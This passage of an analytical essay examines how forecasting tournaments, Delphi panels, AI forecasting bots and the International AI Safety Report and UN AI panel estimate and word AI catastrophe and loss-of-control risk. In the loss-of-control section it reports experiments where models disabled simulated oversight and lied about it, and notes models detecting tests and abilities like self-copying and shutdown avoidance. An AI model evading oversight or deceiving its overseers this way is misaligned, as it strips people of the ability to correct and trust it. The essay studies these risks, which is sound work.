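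The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's. If individual scores follow a bell curve, the median did better than roughly 84 percent of participants. Metaculus has a longer record of the same effect. Its community prediction, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight, has ranked among the site's ten best forecasters over every two-year period since 2016.

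That is decent evidence that a group can forecast better than most of its members. But in the tournament, individual forecasters did not beat simple rules that predicted either no change or a continuation of the current trend. The pooled forecasts did slightly better than the no-change rule, though the evidence for this is weak, and did not beat the trend rule. Such rules are hard to beat on many of the tournament's questions, which concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. A panel should be most useful when a trend breaks, and these questions offered few chances to test that.

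Pooling also corrects only mistakes that differ from person to person. Both groups underestimated AI progress, and no average of their forecasts could have exceeded the higher one.

The review also found that participants' accuracy on the 38 questions had close to zero correlation with each of their long-run risk estimates, so the more accurate participants were neither more nor less worried about the long run than the others. This is a setback for the hope that a panel can earn trust about catastrophe by answering near-term questions well, because in this case a good record gave no reason to prefer 0.4 percent to 3 percent or the reverse. However, the institute could easily have missed a modest link, because with only 38 questions a good deal of each person's score was luck, and few of the questions were about AI. It will be able to check again after 2030, when many more answers come in.

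### Twenty-two people look for the source of their disagreement

In April and May 2023 the institute tried a more intensive method with fewer people. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The project had 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned participants, all domain experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of the concerned participants. The institute chose the two sides for their strong disagreement, so the split does not show how opinion divides elsewhere.

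The participants considered a narrower danger than the tournament's catastrophe, namely extinction or a collapse that kept the world's population below a million or its economy below a trillion dollars a year for at least a million years. At the start, the median sceptic gave this a 0.10 percent chance of happening by 2100 because of AI, and the median concerned participant gave it 25 percent. After eight weeks, the figures were 0.12 and 20 percent. The arguments accounted for little of even this small change. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of those six said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after GPT-4.

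According to the Forecasting Research Institute, poor listening probably does not explain why the two sides failed to agree. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31, and each side could summarize the other's arguments well. Stasser and Titus's students, by contrast, never heard many of the facts.

The two sides also did not expect very different things in the next few years. The participants searched for cruxes, questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates most. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents' estimates from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

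A worked example shows why even a good crux does so little. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk at 1 percent and thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the answer to some question will be yes. A yes would raise the estimate to 3.37 percent, and a no would lower it to 0.41 percent. These numbers fit together, since

0.2 × 3.37 + 0.8 × 0.41 ≈ 1.0

This question is fairly informative by the project's measure. A yes answer would more than triple the sceptic's estimate but still leave it far below 20 percent.

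The two sides also wanted different evidence. The concerned would learn most from the progress of alignment research, while the sceptics wanted evidence of lethal technologies or of AI systems actually seeking power in harmful ways. The sceptics generally put little weight on theoretical arguments with many steps. Research that settled one side's doubts would therefore often fail to persuade the other.

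Most of the disagreement concerned later events. Both sides thought it about 90 percent likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important kinds of thinking. They differed on how much would follow from that:

| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Chance of severe harm from AI in the next thousand years | 30% | 40% |

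Severe harm here includes extinction, the loss of half the population and a fall in average well-being to below 4 out of 10. The two sides nearly agreed on this broader question, but the sceptics spread the danger over the whole thousand years, while the concerned placed most of it before 2100. They differed because sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned began from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as our own, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones.

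The 22 participants learned where they disagreed and which events would change their minds, which probably none of them knew beforehand, but they did not produce a better estimate together. In Goldman's terms, the group would be an expert only in the weak sense, because it knew the state of opinion on AI catastrophe but could not settle the main question. This knowledge is still useful. Some sceptics thought their own low estimates were worryingly high, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", so a government could find that the two sides supported much the same precautions.

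### A standing panel

The institute has since set up a panel that it surveys every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced it with 339 experts, including AI scientists, people from industry, economists and policy researchers. This mix covers more of the composite question than either of the two earlier groups did. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions for comparison.

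The Forecasting Research Institute asked about AI catastrophe in its ninth survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines a catastrophe as an event directly caused by AI in which more than a tenth of the world's population dies within five years. Respondents gave separate answers for a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

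| Median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Optimists and pessimists agreed that rapid progress is more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether so many people would die. Some expected smaller disasters to push governments to act first. Whether that would happen is largely a question for people who study governments, not for computer scientists.

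The panel also forecast a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62 percent chance by the end of 2050 and, if it happens, an even chance of coming by 2035. Because these forecasts concern AI harm and can be tested much sooner, they should be a better guide to the panel's quality than most of the questions in the 2022 tournament.

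Because the panel keeps many of the same members, readers can see whether it learns. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers that the same people gave about nine months apart. Both experts and superforecasters had come to expect AI to have a larger effect on society by 2040, and the superforecasters, who had been more cautious, moved further. The panel may still be updating too slowly. In the same survey, the experts' median forecast was that by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours, with an 80 percent success rate. Before the survey closed in May, METR reported a model that had reached 3.1 hours on the same measure.

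### A median is nobody's reasoned view

The panel's figures for AI catastrophe are medians. For each question, the institute orders the answers from lowest to highest and reports the middle one. A different person may be in the middle each time, so the figures in a table of medians may come from several people. It is possible that no one accepts all of them together or could give reasons for them all.

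Like the economists' medians for output and GDP, they may not even be consistent with one another. Suppose that three panellists estimate the chance of a catastrophe by 2100, and that at most one catastrophe can happen:

| | Caused by AI | Other causes | Any cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panellist 1 | 1% | 9% | 10% |
| Panellist 2 | 10% | 1% | 11% |
| Panellist 3 | 4% | 4% | 8% |
| Median | 4% | 4% | 10% |

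Each panellist's figures add up, but the medians do not.

The institute avoided one version of this problem in the ninth survey. To estimate the share of total danger that experts attribute to AI, it calculated each respondent's own ratio and then took the median. The result was 67 percent with rapid progress and about 30 percent with slow progress. A single overall probability of AI catastrophe is harder to calculate because it also depends on how likely each scenario is. Readers who take those likelihoods from another median and multiply may get a number that no panellist believes.

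The adversarial collaboration is an extreme case. The plain average of the two sides' final medians is about 10 percent, while the geometric mean is 1.7 percent. No one made an argument during the eight weeks that leads to either number. The two groups' separate estimates, roughly 0.1 percent and 20 percent, and the reasons they gave for them are more useful than either average.

A median can also hide a large minority. If 51 panelists say 1 percent and 49 say 40 percent, the median is 1 percent, just as it would be if everyone said 1 percent. A reader would want to know about the 49 higher estimates when the danger is this large.

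Finally, a median forecast can only be as clear as the question. The Forecasting Research Institute revised the panel's launch report after critics pointed out that it misdescribed one result. The respondents had predicted how panellists would later judge the pace of progress, not the pace itself.

### Ten professionals against ten AI systems

Metaculus runs a regular contest that shows more directly what pooling adds, because its questions have answers within months. It compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of ten AI systems, or bots. Bots earn their places by doing well on a separate set of questions. For a yes-or-no question, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. When the answer turns out to be yes, the bots' score against the professionals is

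100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability)

If the bots had said 60 percent and the professionals 65, for example, the bots would score about −8.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals finished ahead by an average of 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear about 94 percent of the time. The gap was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

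The professionals still did better as individuals, and four of the ten beat every bot. The contrast was sharper in the spring, when nine of the ten beat every bot but their team won by only 1.25 points. The ranking slightly exaggerated the individual gap, because it added up points and several bots had missed questions. Still, pooling seems to have helped the bots more than it helped the professionals. One possible reason is that the professionals could see and discuss each other's forecasts before the deadline, so each had already used what the others knew and taking the median added less.

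Adding more members helped only up to a point. In the spring, the best bot alone trailed the professionals by 4.5 points, and teams of two to ten bots trailed by about 2. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots trailed by 12. A panel can therefore lose accuracy by admitting weak members, even though a median is less sensitive to bad answers than an average.

### Could one AI system replace a panel?

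A modern language model has been trained on extensive text from all the fields that a panel is assembled to cover. It also does not depend on colleagues sharing what they know, which was the main difficulty for the teams in the experiments by Li et al.

AI can already answer ordinary forecasting questions with an accuracy that used to require a group of people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 several AI systems were about as accurate as the median of a group of superforecasters. The comparison is imperfect because the institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to extrapolate from them. In November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions.

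The leading system on ForecastBench, made by the company Cassi AI, is organized much like a panel. It breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and has several models make forecasts. Another model then examines their reasoning and produces the final answer. Unlike a median, this last model can compare the reasons for the forecasts as well as the numbers.

On some questions the systems also start with a crowd's opinion. ForecastBench takes some of its questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and gives forecasters the current market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, compared the results with those prices in August. Of the forecasters with enough answers to test, 442 did worse than the price they had been given. None clearly did better, including the best AI (Cassi's system) and the best group of people (the superforecasters,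 measured by their median forecast).

Alexander thinks it is still unclear how well AI forecasters handle conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. The panel's questions about slow and rapid progress are conditional. An AI system that answered them would also face the problem that the tournament could not solve, because a good record on short-range questions might not be evidence that its long-range estimates are accurate.

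If a single AI system has a mistaken idea about how governments respond to disasters, asking it a hundred times will mostly repeat the mistake. People, or models with different training, therefore need to check its forecasts separately. This is especially important for forecasts about AI catastrophe, because the companies that build the underlying models have a stake in the answer.

A panel could already use AI forecasters for the narrower job of forecasting its members' cruxes, such as whether METR will find a particular dangerous ability within a year, and updating those forecasts every day. The members would have to say in advance how each answer would change their estimates of the risk of catastrophe, and outsiders could check whether they changed their estimates as they had said they would.

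## A Delphi study in which experts rated only the AI risks they knew

Forecasting panels usually put the same questions to every member, so an economist's guess about cyberattacks counts as much as a security specialist's estimate. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this by giving 272 experts from 37 countries a list of 24 AI risks and asking them to rate the severity of only those they knew about. Each severity figure therefore combines ratings from between 34 and 163 people. Many of the participants are among the paper's 188 authors, so they have endorsed a set of results that none of them could have produced alone.

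The list is meant to cover all the risks of AI. It ranges from toxic content and loss of privacy to weapons and to AI systems that pursue their own goals. It condenses 1,725 risks that researchers had collected from 74 earlier frameworks.

### Three rounds of anonymous answers

In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions several times without meeting. Between rounds they see one another's answers and reasons, but not who gave them. A famous professor's opinion then carries no extra weight. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer published an early experiment with the method in 1963. Saeri and colleagues ran their version like this:

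1. In September 2025 the experts chose the risks they knew about, rated them, and could add their reasons.
2. In October they saw charts of the group's ratings and the anonymous comments, and could change their own answers.
3. In November they did the same with the October results. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

Some experts did learn from each other. One had thought schools and universities minimally vulnerable to the risks of many AI systems interacting, but switched to "highly vulnerable" after reading the other comments. Stasser and Titus's students mostly failed to pool information this way. Such pooling works only if people write down their reasons, though. A sample feedback screen about AI systems pursuing their own goals shows twelve comments on the experts' reasoning, although 125 people had claimed expertise in that risk.

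The experts also used five-point scales to rate how vulnerable different groups and industries were to each risk, and how responsible each group was for dealing with it. Saeri and colleagues counted a rating as a consensus if at least 90 percent of the answers were within one point of the median and more than 60 percent were exactly on it. (Their supplement gives the second figure as 50 percent.) For example, a median of 4 was a consensus if at least 90 percent of the experts answered 3, 4 or 5, and more than 60 percent answered 4.

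By this rule, the experts agreed mainly on extreme ratings. They reached consensus on 81 percent of the ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable" but only 14 percent of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". For most risks, they rated users and the public as most vulnerable, and the developers and regulators of general-purpose AI as most responsible. One participant objected that blaming regulators for AI risks was like blaming judges for crimes. Saeri and colleagues think more evidence would not settle disagreements about responsibility, because they are largely about values.

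### What counted as a catastrophe

For severity there was no consensus rule, because the experts gave probabilities instead of a single rating. Each of them divided 100 points among five levels of harm that a risk might cause by September 2030. The table gives the definitions for two of the ten kinds of harm on the scale:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 |
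| 2. Minor | Worse injuries, but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

The other kinds of harm include damage to democracy, privacy and the environment. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, told experts to use the highest level that applied if a risk could cause several kinds of harm, so a risk could be rated catastrophic even if it would kill no one.

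The group also calculated an average severity for each risk. As MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains, each level counts in proportion to its probability. For example, a risk with probabilities of 10, 20, 30, 25 and 15 percent for the five levels, in order, has a severity of

0.1 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.25 × 4 + 0.15 × 5 = 3.15

### The results

Experts rated each risk for two scenarios. In "business as usual", organizations and governments carry on as they are and add no protections against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make reasonable, cost-effective efforts. These were the five most severe risks under business as usual:

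| Risk | Experts | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe (95% interval) | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Power centralization | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

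"Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people deliberately using AI to do harm, while "dangerous capabilities" also covers accidents and systems that act against human goals. The order of the five risks means little, since their severity scores differ by only 0.05. The intervals show how much the averages might change with another sample of similar experts, but not how wrong all such experts might be.

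Experts rated 18 of the 24 risks at least 10 percent likely to cause a catastrophe under business as usual. With pragmatic mitigations, five were still above 10 percent: the three in the table, environmental harm (12 percent), and inequality and unemployment (11 percent). The environmental figure comes from only 34 people. No risk fell below 5 percent, even with mitigations.

All these probabilities are averages, and the experts disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophes were. If 90 of the 120 experts on dangerous capabilities had said 5 percent and the other 30 had said 70 percent, the average would have been 21.25 percent, almost the same as the actual average. A reader who sees only the average can't tell such a split panel from one in which everyone said about 20 percent.

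The press also misread the averages. The headline of International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) presented an average probability of about 20 percent as a share of scientists, one in five. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported a one-in-five chance of dangerous weapons capabilities or mass harm "that could kill millions", although the estimate also covered a loss of $100 billion without any deaths.

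### Twenty-four risks and no total

Saeri and colleagues did not ask the experts for the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030, and it can't be calculated from the table because it depends on how the risks are related. If 18 risks each had a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85 percent. If the catastrophes could only happen together, the chance would be no higher than the largest figure in the table, 21.5 percent.

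Saeri and colleagues warn readers not to infer a high overall probability, because the outcomes are probably correlated. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), a press release about the study, adds that the categories overlap. Suppose competing companies release a powerful system too early, regulators fail to stop them, and terrorists use it to make a biological weapon. This single disaster could count under competitive dynamics, governance failure, dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks.

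The study resembles List's distributed premise-based procedure, except that each of its 24 questions combined several premises. A specialist in competition between companies, for example, had to estimate how likely competition was to end in catastrophe, which also depends on weapons, computer security and what governments do. Much of each answer was therefore a guess about subjects outside the expert's field.

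The panel covered a wide range of risks, and its three rounds helped experts on the same risk learn from one another, but nobody had the job of working out how the risks fit together. One way to do this would be to ask specialists in competition how likely companies are to release an unsafe system, and then ask security specialists what criminals could do with it. An easier addition would be to show all 272 experts the finished table and ask them for the overall probability. Each expert would still have to combine the risks alone, but readers would at least learn how much the experts think the risks overlap.

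### What everyone was most worried about

One question did go to all 272 experts. They could choose up to three of the 24 risks that most concerned them over the next five years:

| Risk | Share of experts who chose it |
|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% |
| Power centralization | 23.5% |
| Disinformation and influence | 22.1% |
| Loss of consensus reality | 21.6% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% |

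Three of these were also among the five most severe risks, but competitive dynamics and false information were not. The difference was larger for overreliance on AI, which ranked eighth among the concerns but twentieth by severity.

Saeri and colleagues suggest that the experts may have chosen prominent risks from outside their own fields, or worried about things the severity scale does not capture well. The experts' comments support the second explanation. One chose overreliance because it grows unnoticed and is very hard to reverse, which is a good reason for concern but not for expecting a million deaths by 2030. Similar risks may also have split the vote, since someone worried about lies online could choose false information, disinformation or loss of consensus reality.

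Neither ranking is clearly better. The severity ratings come from people who claim to know each risk, but different people rated different risks. If experts on cyberattacks are gloomier by temperament than experts on privacy, cyberattacks will look worse in the table. The question about top concerns avoids this problem because everyone chose from the full list, but most of them were not experts on most of the risks. The researchers could partly separate differences in temperament from differences between the risks by comparing the ratings that the same person gave to several risks.

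### Objections and replies

The study depends on experts knowing the risks they rated. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research, but they decided for themselves which of the 24 risks they had expertise in. The numbers of experts for the separate risks add up to 2,296, so the average participant claimed expertise in more than eight. Few people can be specialists in eight of these risks, even though some are closely related. The ratings therefore probably reflect general knowledge of AI risk more than the design suggests.

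The participants may also have been unusually worried. Some nominated themselves through a public form. Of the 826 people whose invitations the researchers could track, only 163 completed the survey, and those who fear AI most may have been the most willing to take it. Specialists may also be especially worried about the risks they have chosen to study.

Saeri and colleagues accept all of this and acknowledge that superforecasters tend to give lower estimates of extreme outcomes. They reply that comparing 24 technical risks takes knowledge that generalist forecasters lack. They add that their results broadly agree with those of forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", which is not very reassuring because estimates of 2 percent and 20 percent would also meet that standard.

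The most serious problem is the loose definition of a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it to $100 billion after a pilot test because some risks already cause more than $10 billion in damage every year. The new threshold is still low for a large economy. One participant pointed out that if a million software engineers who each earned $100,000 lost their jobs for a year, their lost income would reach it, even if society as a whole were flourishing.

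In their comments, some experts treated $20 billion a year as the catastrophic level, apparently by spreading the $100 billion over five years. One of them concluded that AI-assisted scams had already passed it. Other experts may have imagined a single disaster. If so, the average combines answers to different questions. By comparison, the threshold for a catastrophe in the 2022 forecasting tournament was about 800 million deaths.

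Saeri and colleagues reply that they needed a common scale for very different harms and adapted the best one they could find. They concede that its levels may not match across types of harm, since a permanent worldwide dictatorship might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. They also say that small changes to the scale could push a risk above or below 10 percent, and that their averages summarize expert beliefs rather than real-world frequencies.

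These cautions are sensible, but they fit badly with how the researchers use the results. Saeri and colleagues write that many safety frameworks would call a 10 percent risk of catastrophe intolerable. In MIT Sloan's press release, co-author Neil Thompson makes the same point about nuclear power and aviation. These comparisons make sense only if 10 percent is a reasonable estimate of how often catastrophes would happen and "catastrophe" means something similar in each case.

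### How accurate Delphi panels are

Delphi panels have a fairly good record on simpler questions. In *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experiments. Delphi groups did better than a plain average of separate answers in 12 studies, worse in two and about equally well in two. They also beat ordinary discussion groups in five studies, lost in one and tied in two. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi groups beat other structured ways of combining opinions.

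Many of these experiments used students and questions from almanacs, so they are weak evidence about how experts judge unprecedented risks. Anonymous rounds can correct a mistake if a panelist knows better and explains why, but they can do little about a mistake that everyone shares, and may make people more confident in it. Sarma and colleagues note that the field has too few forecasts with known outcomes to show whose probabilities are reliable, so better evidence about AI is scarce.

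The 2026 study's forecasts could eventually be tested, since they run out in September 2030. Under business as usual, they imply that at least 2.5 of the 24 risks, on average, should lead to a catastrophe by then. This average is the sum of the probabilities, whether or not the risks are correlated. If no catastrophe happens, that will count only weakly against the experts, because correlated risks may well produce either several catastrophes or none. The forecasts also assume that nobody adds new protections. If governments or companies do, five years without a catastrophe may mean only that the protections worked.

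## The two international scientific reports on AI

Two bodies now review AI research for governments on a continuing basis, unlike a Delphi study, which ends after its last round. One writes the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of a summit of governments at Bletchley Park in England in 2023. The other is a 40-member United Nations panel, which the General Assembly appointed in February 2026. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the first and co-chairs the second. Unlike the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, neither needs governments to approve its text.

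### Many advisers and one person responsible

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that more than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but a team of just over 30 wrote it. Outside specialists commented on early drafts. A complete draft then went to senior researchers, companies, civil society groups and an advisory panel, to which 29 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations each nominated one member.

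The advisory panel "provided technical feedback only", and the writers acted on its comments where they thought it appropriate. A government's nominee could therefore object to a sentence but not block it. In Lackey's terms, the writers were the operative members, so the figure of 100 experts is a poor measure of how many people had a say in the conclusions.

It is less clear whose view the finished text expresses. The writers jointly had full discretion over the content, while Bengio, as chair, has "ultimate responsibility" for it. But according to a disclaimer, the text does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual writer or adviser, or the governments that supported it. The more natural reading of this is that the writers jointly accept the report, whatever each of them thinks privately, rather than that nobody believes it.

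Giving one person the last word is also a mild form of one of List and Pettit's ways out of the discursive dilemma. A chair who can settle a conflict between two chapters makes it easier to produce a consistent text. But readers then have to trust the chair's judgement wherever the writers disagreed, and they can't tell from the finished text where that was.

### How the wording on loss of control has changed

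The report comes closest to the question of AI catastrophe in its section on loss of control. Bengio and colleagues use this term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. Some experts think this could end in human extinction. But the first version of the report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), pointed out that even an irreversible loss of control need not be catastrophic, and people could also cause a catastrophe with AI systems that do exactly what they are told.

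The interim version called the likelihood of extreme control failures "highly contentious". The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), sorted experts into three camps. Some thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and some thought it modestly likely but worth attention because it would be so severe. The 2026 edition describes two camps, experts who consider loss of control implausible and experts who consider it likely enough to merit attention, given how severe it could be.

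People who expect loss of control no longer appear as a separate group. An expert who puts the probability at 2 percent now belongs to the same group as one who puts it at 60 percent. The writers may only have wanted a shorter sentence, but a minister who reads it will not learn that some experts think loss of control is likely. Neither wording indicates how many experts hold each view.

The section gives no probability of its own. Bengio and colleagues list the lack of detailed threat models and uncertainty estimates among the gaps in the evidence, which is a reasonable basis for not giving a number. Elsewhere they report other people's forecasts, including estimates of the chance that AI research will speed up so much that two years bring as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. In a pilot study, the median AI forecasting expert put this chance at 20 percent and the median superforecaster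 put it at 8 percent.

The report could have treated loss of control or catastrophe in the same way, since the Forecasting Research Institute, which helped with its forecasts of AI capabilities, had published estimates of AI catastrophe years earlier. The argument against this is that people tend to repeat a number from an official report without its caveats, as newspapers did with the Delphi study. But the phrase "some experts" also misleads people, because each reader imagines a different number.

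### Three conditions that nobody multiplies

Bengio and colleagues are more helpful on why experts disagree. They describe three conditions that would all have to hold for loss of control to occur:

- AI systems have the capabilities to undermine human control.
- They have a propensity to use those capabilities in that way.
- People deploy them where they have the access and opportunity to do harm.

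The section then reviews the evidence on each. In laboratory experiments, for example, models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" have disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about what they had done. Models can also increasingly tell when someone is testing them, so a good test result is weaker evidence of good behaviour than it used to be. On deployment, the writers expect competition to tempt companies to give systems more access and use fewer safeguards.

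This is most of the work that a premise-based procedure requires, but the writers stop before the integration step. Suppose that one expert gives the first condition a probability of 0.8, the second 0.5 if the first holds, and the third 0.5 if the first two hold. The probability that all three hold is then 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 20 percent. A second expert agrees about the first and third but puts the second at 0.05, which gives 2 percent. Anyone who saw all six numbers would know that the two experts differ only about whether capable systems would turn against human control, and that research on this would do the most to bring them together. (The products are upper limits on the probability of loss of control, because the three conditions may be necessary without being sufficient.)

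The report makes much firmer claims about the present than about the future. It states without qualification that current systems lack the capabilities for loss of control, partly because AI agents cannot yet work alone for long enough. This judgement rests on research published before December 2025, when agents could complete software tasks that take a person about half an hour, with an 80 percent success rate. By May 2026, METR had reported a model that reached 3.1 hours on the same measure. That result doesn't refute the judgement, which also depends on several other abilities, but the judgement can't be taken as a description of systems in late 2026.

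### Forty members and three months

The UN panel has a broader task and a more formal origin. The UN's *FAQ* on the panel explains that the General Assembly established it in August 2025 to assess the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI every year. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied. The Secretary-General proposed 40 members, and the General Assembly appointed them. No country has more than two members, and 19 of the 40 are women. At their first meeting in March 2026, the members elected Bengio and the Nobel Peace Prize-winning journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs.

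They then had about three months to write a report for a meeting of governments in Geneva in July. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online, and published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July. The United Nations (2026) announced that the first comprehensive report would follow in 2027, with shorter briefs on particular subjects as needed. The panel's list of possible subjects for briefs includes the environment, child safety and financial markets, but not loss of control, although the panel says the list is incomplete.

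The members were chosen for outstanding expertise in "AI and related fields". They include computer scientists and people who work on policy and ethics, so the panel probably covers more of a composite question than a group of machine-learning researchers would. It is harder to judge whether the panel has enough people who study weapons, computer security or the behaviour of governments, because the report lists members by country, not field.

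### What a broad consensus commits anyone to

The panel describes its report as a "broad consensus" and adds that "no member is expected to endorse every single point". This caveat is reasonable for a long document. A member who was 99 percent sure of each of 200 independent statements would have only a 13 percent chance of being right about all of them, so a careful person should not endorse every one.

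The disclaimer covers every statement equally. Suppose a report makes 100 points and each of the panel's 40 members accepts 90 of them. If the rejections are spread evenly, 36 members support each point. If every member rejects the same ten points, the report contains ten claims that nobody on the panel believes. The disclaimer would fit both reports, so a reader could not tell them apart.

So the panel's view is at most summative for the report as a whole, meaning that most members agree with most of it. For any single sentence, readers can infer only that the members jointly accepted it, and an unknown number of them may think it false. This matters much more for a sentence about catastrophe, where members are most likely to disagree, than for one about how many people use chatbots.

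In their own statements in the UN's press release, the co-chairs went further than the panel's report. Bengio said that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm. Ressa said that the risks "to societies, to security, and to our species" were too high. Journalists could easily report both statements as findings of the panel, but the other 38 members have signed only the report.

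### "May lead to catastrophic outcomes"

In the main passage on catastrophe, one paragraph of the summary, the panel writes that the gap between rapidly improving capabilities and effective ways of managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". As examples, it says that people with little training might use AI to do harm in areas such as biotechnology and computer security, and that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems.

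The panel does not define a catastrophe or give its probability, and "may" is true of anything possible. In other passages it says that a risk increases but not how large it is. For instance, it says that the risk of losing control of AI agents "grows significantly" as they gain more independence. That would be correct whether the risk rose from 0.01 to 0.05 percent or from 5 to 25 percent.

The panel also lists seven subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions. One is the use of AI by terrorists and other private groups to make biological or chemical weapons. The panel thinks that AI is lowering the expertise this requires, but that the extent of the danger is poorly understood. The other six include jobs, productivity, the environment and how well governance works. The list omits loss of control, though the panel elsewhere calls keeping AI agents controllable an unsolved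 problem. The omission may mean little, since the seven are only examples. But Bengio and colleagues had discussed the gap in knowledge about loss of control at some length five months earlier.

### Can a panel be expert on a question it may only partly discuss?

The resolution that created the panel limits its work to "the non-military domain", so the panel leaves out autonomous weapons. It also leaves out military chemical and biological misuse, which is why its list of gaps mentions only private groups.

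One defence of this arrangement is that a panel can be expert on part of a question and say so. Suppose it concluded that civilian uses of AI had a 3 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by some date. If the chance from military uses were 0.1 percent, the total would be between 3 and 3.1 percent, and the omission would hardly matter. If the chance from military uses were 10 percent, the total would be between 10 and 13 percent, and the panel would have left out most of the danger. In either case it could truthfully say "at least 3 percent", which would be useful to governments.

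This defence assumes that the civilian part can be estimated separately, which is doubtful. Bengio and colleagues note that governments increasingly see AI as strategically important, and may hesitate to slow their own developers if they think other countries will not do the same. How carefully a company tests its systems could therefore depend on a military rivalry that the UN panel is not allowed to assess. A civilian estimate would have to include some assumption about that rivalry, and the panel cannot defend the estimate if it cannot discuss the assumption.

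The panel could partly avoid the problem by giving conditional answers, such as one probability if the major powers cooperate and another if they do not. Some other body would then have to study how likely cooperation is and combine the results. But Uygun Tunç defines an expert as an informant whose statements are complete as well as competent and honest. A panel that has to leave out part of the answer does not meet this standard for AI catastrophe as a whole, however good its members are. It could still meet the standard for the civilian part.

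### The objections of Tucker, Dignum and colleagues

A week after the report came out, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden published a response, *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum et al., 2026). They argue that the panel asks the public to trust it without showing how it works. One of the five, Virginia Dignum, had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating such a panel.

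Their most important objection is that the panel smooths over disagreement, even though its mandate is to document disagreement as well as consensus. They slightly misquote the disclaimer as saying that "no member endorses every point", which would mean that every member had rejected something. The objection is right about catastrophe but too sweeping about other topics. On economics, the panel reports that some forecasters expect AI to add less than 1 percent to productivity over ten years, while output rises about tenfold in one scenario of full automation. It also explains that the forecasters differ mainly over how labour markets would absorb AI. The panel could have explained the disagreement about catastrophe in the same way, which makes the single word "may" harder to excuse.

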